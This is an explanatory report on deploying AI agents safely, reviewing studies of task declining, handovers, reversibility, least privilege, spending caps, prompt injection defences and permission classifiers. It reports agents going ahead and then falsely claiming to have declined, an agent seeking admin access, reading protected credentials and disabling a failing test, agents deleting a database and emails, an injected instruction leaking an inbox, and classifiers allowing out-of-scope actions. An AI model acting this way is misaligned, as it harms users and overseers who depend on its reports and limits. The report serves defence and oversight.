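*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents' actions directly, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other task changes one detail, for example by removing a parameter or making two records conflict, so that the agent should refuse or ask instead. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and random choice can't score above 25%.

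The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, agents acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but declined correctly in only 59.1% of the others. Runs on the tasks that agents should have declined ended in four ways:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Held back but did not say so | 17.8% |
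| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Took the action, then claimed to have declined | 2.6% |

An agent that declines a task without telling the user does no direct harm, but the user won't know that the task still needs attention. Acting and then claiming to have declined is more dangerous, because the user has no reason to look for damage. GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten runs on tasks that involved changing something.

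Under the handover rule, agents should be more cautious when a mistake would do more harm. Yet they declined correctly in 58.5% of tasks that would have changed records, compared with 61.8% of tasks that involved only providing information. Three models wrongly tried to transfer $5 million. The transfers failed only because the simulated account held too little money, so they were near misses rather than safe failures.

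GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were among the newest models in the study, and their makers have since released stronger ones, but greater ability may not solve the problem. Newer Claude and Gemini models declined tasks when they should more often than their predecessors did, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks but worse at declining when they should.

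Agents may also keep going after finding out that they are stuck. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents bugs to fix and then broke something in the environment. In one run, the folder containing the code was read-only and only an administrator could change that. The agent had enough evidence of this by its fifth step. It then tried to gain administrator access, read protected credentials and disabled the failing test, and it stopped only when it ran out of steps.

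The study covered eight models and 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each. When a task needed outside help, the agents gathered enough evidence to know this in 98.6% of runs, but about a third of runs still used all 80 steps. Every unsafe request the researchers detected came after that evidence had appeared.

Chen and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for escalating to a person, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that used up every step fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with unsafe requests after the evidence fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The agents unnecessarily handed over a few tasks that would have recovered on their own. The tool hardly helped Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used it. For that model, the researchers added a monitor to the harness that prompted the model to review its remaining work when it appeared stuck. The share of tasks solved once the environment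 was repaired rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

### What a handover must contain

The person who takes over needs to know what the agent has already done. In the study by Chen and colleagues, agents almost always named the obstacle and the help they needed, but 35.7% of their reports only partly described their progress and testing. If the refund agent hands over a case without mentioning that it has already sent the payment, staff may pay the customer again.

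*EARS* (2026), which deals with agents that report to a coordinating agent, similarly requires that when an agent stops, it explains why and what the coordinator can do next. For the refund agent, a useful note would give the order number, the amount, any payment already made and the policy question staff need to answer. The harness, rather than the agent, can fill in the payment record so that a mistake by the agent doesn't mislead staff.

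*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) cites usage data in which agents escalated 1% to 3% of the time. A low handover rate like this doesn't by itself show success, because the agents may have failed to ask for help when they needed it.

### Falling back to a simpler method

A fallback keeps a service running when its main method fails. The refund agent's harness might switch to a cheaper model when the main one is unavailable, or use yesterday's price list when the price lookup fails. A fallback is safe only if the deployer knows how often the substitute is wrong and has limited the harm its mistakes can do.

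tianpan.co's *The Agent That Refuses to Fail Loud*, a blog post, argues that fallbacks turn loud failures into silent ones. A system may retry a failed call, switch to a cheaper model, repair that model's malformed output and log a warning that nobody reads. Every request appears to succeed while the answers get worse. The post offers an argument and not measurements, but the personal assistant that Wu studied did run for five days without its filter in much this way.

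The post supports keeping fallbacks, because outside services will sometimes fail, but the harness should record each time one is used, including what failed and what replaced it. Staff can then count these events and check whether answers that came through the fallback are worse than the rest. Each fallback also needs a limit on what it may hide. A retry can reasonably hide a brief overload, for example, but if retries continue for hours, the harness should alert someone.

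Suppose the cheaper fallback model makes three more wrong refunds per 100 requests than the main one. If it handles 2% of the retailer's 10,000 monthly requests, it adds six wrong refunds, or $720 at $120 each. If the main model keeps failing and the fallback handles 30% of requests, it adds 90 wrong refunds, or $10,800. An alarm that goes off when the fallback handles more than 5% of requests would reveal the problem, even though no request returned an error message.

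The post also suggests switching off one fallback at a time on a copy of live traffic. This shows how much the system has been relying on each fallback, which may be more than the team assumed.

### Acting so that a mistake can be undone

A reliable way to undo an action reduces *L*, so the agent can act on more cases itself. Suppose a mistaken large refund costs $5,000, but staff can cancel it for $20 before the money leaves the company. If they catch every mistake, the limit in the handover rule rises from 0.12% to 30%. If they catch nine in ten, a mistake still costs $518 on average, and the limit rises to only about 1.2%.

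Deployers can stage an agent's changes, holding them in a separate place until someone commits them to the real system. Another option is a snapshot, a saved copy of the system's state that staff can restore later. However, restoring a snapshot of a whole order database would also erase any valid orders that arrived after it was taken.

Once an action has taken effect, sometimes the only remedy is a compensating transaction, a new action that cancels out the old one. To recover a mistaken $80 refund, for example, the retailer might charge the customer's card. The charge can fail if the customer has closed the card, and it doesn't restore the customer's trust.

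A request key prevents a duplicate payment instead of undoing it. Suppose the payment service issues a refund but its reply gets lost. The agent gets a timeout, which doesn't show whether the refund went through, and tries again. If the harness attached a unique key to the first request, the service will have stored that key with the result. When the retry arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without making another payment. The harness must derive the key from the refund, for example from the order and item numbers. If it creates a new key for every tool call, the service will treat the retry as a new refund and pay the customer twice.

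### YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that combines staging with snapshots. When an agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS keeps the change in a separate store and leaves the original intact. The agent sees the changed version and can continue working. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot, but only the user can commit the changes to the real files.

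Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one task, a program meant to check code for errors deleted source files. The agent was not told to look for damage, but in 8 of the 11 tasks it noticed it and restored the previous snapshot. Without YoloFS, the same agent avoided the damage in only one task.

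In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes but thought they were normal. A deployment script deleted the source folder after copying its contents, an installer replaced the user's settings with defaults, and a repair tool rewrote two settings files. YoloFS kept all of these changes staged, so the user could still reject them.

The test was small. The researchers wrote the tasks themselves, and each project had at most 41 lines of code. They also did not test whether real users would reject the three remaining changes, which a user might find as plausible as the agent did.

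Reversibility also reduced interruptions. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed the user's input 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and its success rate was about the same (99% and 98%).

YoloFS protects only files. The PocketOS agent deleted the database by sending a command to Railway over the internet, so a file system on the agent's own computer could not have undone the deletion.

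### What cannot be undone

If an agent leaks a password, the deployer can change it but can't undo anything a thief has already done with it. A customer who has read a misdirected email will still know what was in it. A compensating transaction won't recover money that a fraudster has withdrawn and spent.

For this reason, YoloFS controls access to secrets before the agent reads them. If a command tries to open a file that holds a login key, YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user, and it refuses access if the user doesn't answer in time.

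Deployers can make some irreversible actions reversible by delaying them. Sending an email is staged if the email first waits ten minutes in an outbox, and so is deleting a storage volume on Railway, which takes effect only after 48 hours. A delay helps only if someone checks the action before it takes effect. It can do harm when the action is urgent, such as warning a customer about fraud.

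## Forbidden actions and least-privilege access

Some irreversible actions are not part of an agent's job. A refund agent never needs to delete the order database, so the retailer can forbid the deletion outright instead of relying on a delay or a backup. A rule that forbids an action in all circumstances is a do-not-cross boundary.

"Never do anything destructive" is too vague to serve as a boundary, because software can't enforce it and two readers may disagree about what it covers. A usable boundary specifies four things:

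| Part | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Action | Changing or deleting records |
| Resource | The orders table in the live database |
| Authority | The agent's account may never do this, and only the database administrator can alter the rule |
| Enforcement | The database rejects the command |

Deployers can easily overlook whose authority an agent acts under. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and so "the unit of accountability". If the refund agent logs in with an employee's account, the principal is the employee. The database then can't block the agent from doing anything the employee is allowed to do, and its log won't show which of them acted.

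### Rules in the prompt and rules in the system

A rule in the prompt works only if it is still in the model's context and the model applies it at the right moment. In 56 of the file-misuse reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent did not follow an instruction. An instruction had dropped out of the context in 28 of these reports, and the agent ignored an instruction in 38, so at least ten reports involved both problems. One agent wrote that it tends to "skip the step of checking the rules" when it is busy with a problem.

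Models also break rules they have been given. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) gave an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters the airline policy from τ²-bench and checked its actions against 16 of the policy's clauses. Of the tool calls that changed a record, 66.3% broke at least one clause, and many of these lacked the customer's confirmation. The figure falls to 36.8% if a single "yes" counts as confirmation for several changes that the agent announced together. Larger models may do better, but the older Llama 3.3 70B did worse, with 86.9% on the stricter count.

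If the database enforces the rule instead, it no longer matters how the model interprets it. The database rejects a deletion from an account without delete permission and returns an explicit error to the agent. This kind of failure is limited in scope and usually easy to notice, since agents that were denied permission in experiments by Kaynar and colleagues mostly reported it honestly.

The harness can also enforce rules, and it has information that the database lacks, such as whether the customer has agreed to a change. But a rule in the harness covers only the calls that pass through it, while a limit in the payment service applies to every program that uses the account. Prompt rules are still useful for judgements that software can't test, such as how lenient to be when a parcel arrives late. They also stop the agent from wasting steps on actions that the system will reject.

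### Least privilege and fail-safe defaults

Two of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper on computers shared by many people apply directly to agents. One is least privilege, which means that every program and every user operates with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They justify it mainly as a way to limit the damage from an accident or error, so it applies even when there is no attacker. It also shortens investigations, because fewer programs could have misused a given privilege.

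Under fail-safe defaults, a program starts with no access and the designer lists what it may do. Saltzer and Schroeder prefer this to starting with full access and listing what is forbidden, because a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly. A mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to allow something dangerous, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

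Suppose the retailer's engineers add a tool that issues store credit. If the agent's rules only list prohibitions, the agent can issue credit immediately, even though nobody has considered whether it should. With a list of permitted actions instead, the agent can't use the tool until someone adds it to the list.

Do-not-cross boundaries are useful even when an agent is denied everything outside its list of permissions, because that list grows. An engineer in a hurry may give the agent wider access to finish one job and forget to withdraw it. An explicit prohibition that overrides any later permission keeps the forbidden action blocked when this happens.

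### Credentials and data stores

The retailer can apply both principles to the refund agent in steps, starting by giving the agent its own account. Amazon's Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access before the December 2025 outage. With a separate account, the retailer can cut off the agent without locking out an employee. When the agent works on behalf of a particular person, it should be able to do only what both accounts allow. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams that run agents, one of which copies each user's permissions to the agent. This keeps the agent within the user's access, but that may still be far more than the task requires.

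Reading and writing should be separate permissions. Much of the refund agent's work is looking things up, and broad searches can run on a read-only copy of the database, where no command affects the live records. One team in the interviews lets its agent investigate faults and write bug reports for engineers, but not change the live system. But the copy can be out of date. An agent that reads an hour-old copy could miss a refund that staff issued ten minutes ago and pay it again, so the last check before a payment should use the live record.

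The retailer can also limit which tables and rows the agent can read. The refund agent needs orders, payments and returns but not payroll, and it needs only the rows for the customer it is serving. With a row limit, one bad run can expose one customer's orders instead of everyone's. The harness should take the customer number from the login, because if the model supplies it, a wrong number could expose another customer's data.

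Credentials can also be limited in time. When a case opens, the harness might request a credential that works only for that customer and expires after 30 minutes. The PocketOS agent could not have used the token it found if that token had expired when Crane finished the domain work.

Short-lived credentials offer little protection if the agent can also find permanent ones. The machine that runs the agent should therefore hold no production secrets, including in old scripts, logs and settings files. The harness can keep the key to the payment service and add it to each request after the model has written the tool call, so the key never enters the model's context.

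Only an account that the agent can't use should have authority to delete backups. Saltzer and Schroeder call this separation of privilege and credit Roger Needham with explaining its value in 1973. If a lock needs two keys, different people can hold them, so no single accident or breach of trust is enough to open it. If the agent deletes the live database by mistake, the retailer can still restore it from a backup.

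### Spending caps

The refund agent handles about 333 requests a day, worth about $26,700. Suppose the payment service rejects any refund above $200 and stops paying once the day's refunds reach $40,000. Ordinary refunds still go through, and staff handle the rare larger ones.

| Event | Paid in error without caps | Paid in error with caps |
|---|---|---|
| A format change turns 25 refunds of $80 into $8,000 each | $198,000 | $0, and staff take 25 cases |
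| A fault produces 1,000 duplicate refunds of $80 in one night | $80,000 | At most $40,000 |
| The agent misreads the clearance code on about seven orders a day | About $530 a day | About $530 a day |

The daily cap limits how much the agent can refund in a day, but not how quickly. A faulty agent could pay 200 refunds of $200 in a few minutes and use up the whole $40,000 before anyone answered an alarm. An hourly cap of $4,000 would be more than three times the average hour's refunds, and it would reduce the worst loss in ten minutes from $40,000 to $4,000. The counter also has to count refunds from all copies of the agent together. If the harness runs ten copies and each has its own $40,000 allowance, the real limit is $400,000. A payment service that can't read the counter should refuse the payment, in keeping with fail-safe defaults.

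Caps need adjusting when business changes. If refunds double after Christmas to $53,300 a day, a $40,000 cap would hold up a quarter of them by value. Someone has to raise the cap beforehand, and that person's authority must be separate from the agent's.

Many small wrong refunds can pass under both caps, as the clearance error shows. In principle, wrong refunds could fill the gap between the usual $26,700 and the $40,000 limit every day, which would cost about $400,000 a month without any payment being rejected. A lower cap would shrink the gap but block more valid refunds. A rule about the order works better here, because ordinary software can check for the clearance code before each payment and refuse the refund if the code is present. That rule stops the clearance error completely, but the retailer still has to check a sample of the agent's payments to catch wrong refunds that nobody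 has foreseen.

### Prompt injection

An agent's access also matters because other people may try to misuse it. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a customer's message. The model may follow them as though they came from the user, because language models receive their instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart.

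*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The tasks are to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to Slack, a workplace chat service. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The agent forwards the inbox and then posts the summary. The user sees a finished task and may never learn of the leak.

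*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its special privileges by someone who has fewer privileges. Engineers can fix the traditional kind, but the article argues that nobody can fully remove the risk from a language model. Deployers should therefore reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and a language model may be unsuitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

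A deployer should therefore judge an agent's access by what an attacker could do with it. The refund agent reads messages from strangers, and if its account can see every customer's orders, any of those strangers might obtain them. The NCSC advises constraining a model's actions with deterministic safeguards, meaning code that always gives the same output for the same input, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. The NCSC also advises giving a model no more privileges than the party it is dealing with. The row limit applies this advice to the refund agent by letting it see only the current customer's orders.

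In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from five countries published joint guidance on agents. The notice from the US agency, CISA (2026), lists privilege escalation, in which a program gains more access than it should have, among the new risks. According to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), the guidance recommends never giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and using them only for low-risk tasks. Many deployers had already gone beyond this advice. In a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data. The teams they interviewed put quality ahead of security and relied on general security measures such as read-only access.

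### Two systems that check tool calls

Shi and colleagues built Progent to give an agent access for one task at a time. Its rules state which tools the agent may call and with what arguments, and it blocks any call that no rule permits. The rules change during the task:

1. A language model reads the user's request and writes the first rules. In the email example, they permit only a search for the email with the to-do list.
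2. After each tool result, the model proposes new rules. Once the agent has found the list, it needs to read recent emails and post to Slack.
3. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, determines whether the new rules permit any call that the old ones did not.
4. If they only remove permissions, they take effect at once. If they add any, they need approval.

The line about forwarding the inbox may mislead the model into proposing that the agent be allowed to send email. The solver identifies this as an expansion of the agent's permissions, and the approver can refuse it.

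Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, chat and office tasks with planted instructions. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without Progent and 1.0% with it. In that test, Progent approved every expansion automatically, which imitates a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules, no attacks succeeded. The agent completed 76.3% of ordinary tasks with Progent and 79.4% without it, according to figures that Yu and colleagues cite.

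NOMOS, a system built by Yu and colleagues, uses a language model to translate the deployer's written policy into rules once, before the agent starts work, instead of deriving rules from each request. Ordinary software then checks for rules that can't work. It repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% for the shop. One policy clause required the agent to authenticate the customer before any action, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two tools that perform it. During a conversation, the gate relies on tool results and the customer's messages, never on the agent's own claims.

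| τ²-bench | Without NOMOS | With NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: changes that broke policy | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Airline: tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Retail: changes that broke policy | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Retail: tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Neither difference in completed tasks is statistically significant. The airline result also makes the gate look better than it is, because many airline tasks seem to count as completed when the agent changes nothing. With Llama 3.3 70B, the number of changes fell from 413 to 28 over 250 runs, while the share of tasks completed rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. At least 89 of the 117 runs completed with the gate can't have included any change. The retail result is more convincing, since the agent made almost as many changes with the gate (582) as without it (611).

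Translating a policy into rules can miss important clauses. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 broke two clauses that had never become rules. One of those clauses governs where a refund may go, which a retailer would need to enforce.

Yu and colleagues also ran both systems on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using the same open-weight model:

| AgentDojo banking | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
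|---|---|---|
| No protection | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |

The comparison favours NOMOS, the researchers' own system. AgentDojo has no written policy, so the researchers wrote one and revised it after seeing how ordinary tasks went. There were only 16 ordinary tasks, so the difference in completed tasks between NOMOS and Progent could also be due to chance. In other parts of AgentDojo, NOMOS reduced task completion by up to 76 percentage points, mainly on legitimate tasks that required the agent to act on something it had read, such as an address in a document. A rule that checks whether the user named the target cannot distinguish these tasks from injections.

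In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a third system that also checks each tool call immediately before it runs. They argue that inspecting a tool before installation isn't enough, because a safe version and one that leaks data can look identical at that stage. PACE had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. It reduced task success by at most three points, a smaller drop than with the other two systems.

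### Objections

To apply least privilege, someone has to know what access a program will need. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a language model can behave like many different programs, so no single list of permissions fits it. Often there is also no developer to write the list, only a user who may know nothing about security. Zhong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about file access, because the files an agent has to open depend on the task.

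Granting access during the task, as Progent does, answers much of this objection. Only 6% of Progent's rule changes on AgentDojo were expansions that would need approval. YoloFS leaves decisions about sensitive files until the agent tries to open them. Somebody still has to make those decisions, and a user who approves carelessly will give the agent too much access. Many production agents are also more predictable than the objection implies. In 16 of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied, the agent followed a workflow its developers had laid out in advance. The objection is stronger for personal assistants and coding agents than for a refund agent.

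Tight limits also block legitimate work, and people respond by removing them. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox, a restricted area that confines commands to certain files, did not suit the task. Sandboxes blocked software tests and builds, and some harnesses then offered to run the command again without the sandbox. After repeated offers, users turned the sandbox off. A strict limit can therefore protect less than a looser one that people leave in place. Saltzer and Schroeder listed ease of use among their eight principles for this reason. Code can also block actions that any employee would allow. In the banking test, NOMOS blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill.

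A deployer can measure how much legitimate work a limit would block before switching it on. Yu and colleagues replayed their rules over records of earlier runs and found that one draft rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in runs that had succeeded. The retailer could test its $200 cap on last month's refunds in the same way. If 3% of them exceeded the cap, it would send 300 cases a month to staff, which would cost $1,800 at $6 each. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the retailer could lose to large mistaken refunds.

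A permitted action can still be wrong, as the clearance refunds were. An agent also needs no special access to give a customer false information about the returns policy, and Progent does not cover attacks that change only what an agent writes. Limits such as spending caps or a delay before payments go out can reduce the harm from permitted actions that turn out to be wrong.

The last objection is that rules based on a command's text can miss what the command does. Many harnesses use such rules to allow or block commands, and Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which a filter failed to recognise a command's effect. Several commands can do the same thing, and what a command does can depend on the files and settings present when it runs. Several popular harnesses ship more than 100 filter rules, some in thousands of lines of code, and still can't cover every case.

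A rule attached to the resource avoids this problem. A rule on a file applies to every attempt to open it, whatever command the agent uses. An agent using a database account without delete permission can't delete anything, however it words the request. Rules on tool calls work almost as well when each tool has one clear effect, such as refunding a given amount on a given order. They are much weaker for a tool that runs any command the agent types, because the effect isn't visible in the call. Where the job allows it, a deployer can therefore give the agent a few narrow tools instead of a general command line.

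## Human approval and supervision

An agent with limited access can still take permitted actions that turn out to be wrong, so deployers often ask a person to check its work. The person can approve each action, approve a plan, watch the run or review the result.

| Form of supervision | What the person can know | What they can stop | What they can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The next step, though often not its effect | That step, before it happens | Earlier steps only if they are reversible |
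| Approving a plan | What the agent intends to do | The whole task, before it starts | Nothing needs undoing yet |
| Watching a run | What the agent has done so far, if the display shows it | Later steps, if the stop control works in time | Earlier steps only if they are reversible |
| Reviewing the result | The outcome and the full trajectory | Nothing, unless the harness has held the changes back | Whatever backups or cancellation allow |

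Suppose the refund agent has to refund 400 orders after a product recall. If an employee must approve each action, they have to answer 400 prompts. If they approve a plan instead, they check one list and may notice that it includes the wrong batch, but the agent could still depart from the list later. An employee who watches the run might stop it after 50 wrong payments. One who reviews the result the next morning can compare all 400 payments with the recall notice, but the money may already be gone. If the harness holds the payments overnight, staff can still cancel them after that review.

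For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners set limits in advance, monitored the agent or reviewed its work afterwards. How closely they looked depended on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task.

### What approval assumes

The case for having a person approve individual actions assumes that the person sees the action's real effect, has the time and knowledge to judge it, pays attention, and can refuse before any harm occurs. If one of these assumptions is false, the deployer may end up with a record of someone approving a mistake that nobody caught.

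### Seeing the real effect

Approval prompts usually show a command but not its effect. This problem appears in some of the file-misuse reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. Even a fully visible action can mislead the user if its meaning depends on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent puts raw invoice rows in a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the breach.

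Hossain and colleagues showed 80 volunteers such requests in one of four formats. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
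| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but with 20 people per format, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Reviewers in ordinary work see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did, and may be less suspicious.

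The best format also relies on software that traces where each file came from. In a separate test, this software detected 89% of 120 violations. A reviewer would not have seen the combined effect in the other 11%. When Hossain and colleagues let the software block actions directly, the share of unsafe actions that went through fell from 43% to 5% for one agent. If software can detect that an action breaks a rule, a deployer may do better to block the action than to describe it to a reviewer.

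### Time and knowledge

A plain description doesn't ensure a good decision either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task.

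One group approved or refused every action and blocked 60% of the seven. They spent 142 seconds on 18 decisions, about eight seconds each. The retailer's staff need six minutes to handle a refund case, so eight seconds is too little time to read the order and the policy.

A second group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. This group blocked the seven actions only 40% of the time. Participants had been asked about and had approved 133 of the 148 actions that went ahead.

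For the third group, a model reviewed the actions first. It passed eight and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants still approved 46% of those seven.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. In the first group, 88% allowed the assistant to phone the airport and confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Yan measured whether an action was part of the assigned task, not whether it did harm. Yan also recruited extra participants only for the standing-rules group, so assignment to groups was not fully random.

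Experts also have gaps in their knowledge of what agents do. The practitioners in the study by Salerno and colleagues understood what they could observe directly, such as changed files, but were less sure what data an agent used or what it did in the background.

### Attention and approval fatigue

People who answer many similar prompts tend to stop reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

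The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because most requests are probably harmless. If 3% of requests should have been refused and users refused exactly those, the approval rate would still be 97%. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design rather than because they spotted a danger.

Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. An automated classifier, a model that decides whether to allow an action, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

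The classifier stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that the classifier would have allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have blocked 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, and 110 would still have gone through.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but it could also occur because people who click quickly may be more likely to reach 50 prompts than careful readers.

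The setting was artificial, and the testers were not protecting their own code or data. A developer with a live database at risk might read more carefully, but the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it chose clearly dangerous commands, which a classifier can recognise more easily than ambiguous ones. The experiment also gives no figure for how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked.

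Willison (2026) discusses Anthropic's article in the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Willison accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands and asks for independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

Many Claude Code users have stopped reviewing some commands. According to Anthropic, 62% have either bypassed permission prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since users may approve only out of fatigue.

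### Refusing before the harm

An approval step meets the fourth premise if the harness waits for the answer and then runs exactly what the person approved. If an employee approves an $80 refund and the agent then changes the amount, the harness has to ask again. Salerno and colleagues also recommend distinguishing the refusal of one action from the refusal of a whole approach. Otherwise, a user who says no may get another prompt for a similar step.

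Watching a run gives weaker protection. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that began deleting a Meta employee's email. She repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect. By the time she ended the program from her computer, the agent had deleted more than 200 messages. Wang and colleagues found 60 incidents in which a failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it. The agent was leading the work in 54 of them.

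A system may also lack an approval step for actions that need one. In another of their incidents, an attacker induced a financial company's agent to export 45,000 customer records. The export required no approval, and the system logged it only after the data had left.

### Replacing the person with a classifier

Anthropic's remedy for approval fatigue is auto mode, in which a classifier decides on most of the actions that would otherwise prompt the user. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how a decision works:

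1. The harness allows some low-risk kinds of action without consulting the classifier.
2. For the rest, a fast first stage answers yes or no, and leans towards blocking.
3. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about it before deciding.
4. If the second stage blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness turns to the user.

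The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to allow a bad action.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls from the company's own staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

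Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate* and found a much higher miss rate. They wrote 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but its limits were not, such as cancelling "the stale jobs" on a computing cluster shared with other people. The agent attempted 142 actions beyond what the answer key allowed, and 115 of them (81%) went ahead.

Ji and colleagues say that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because the two tests used different kinds of cases. Anthropic's 52 actions came from real sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so a person had already recognised each one as a problem. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Their 81% miss rate also includes actions that the product allows without running the classifier. The classifier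 missed 70% of the actions it checked.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and on two other coding agents, Codex and Qwen Code. The three products' checkers approved 54% to 93% of the out-of-scope actions. Unstated rules explain many of the remaining errors, since 132 of the 143 actions broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the earlier tool results. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old files without saying that it should delete only the user's own.

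The researchers then added a statement of what the agent could change and resubmitted the same actions. The table compares the results for Claude Code's checker with those from the earlier tests.

| Test of Claude Code's checks | Harmful or out-of-scope actions allowed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions by its staff's agents | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, clearly dangerous commands | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
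| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 81% of 142 | 20% of 111 |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier judged | 70% of 91 | 32% of 69 |
| Yang and colleagues, original requests | 67% of 24 | 42% |
| Yang and colleagues, limits stated | 8% of 24 | 2% |

The checkers for Codex and Qwen Code improved too, but still missed 20% to 26% of the actions. Codex's checker had rated some of the actions it still missed as poorly authorised, but allowed them because the risk seemed moderate. Decisions also varied between attempts. When Claude Code's checker was tested three times on the same 24 actions, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

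Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. This is a best case, because the stated limits came from the answer key, and a real user may forget a limit or describe it wrongly.

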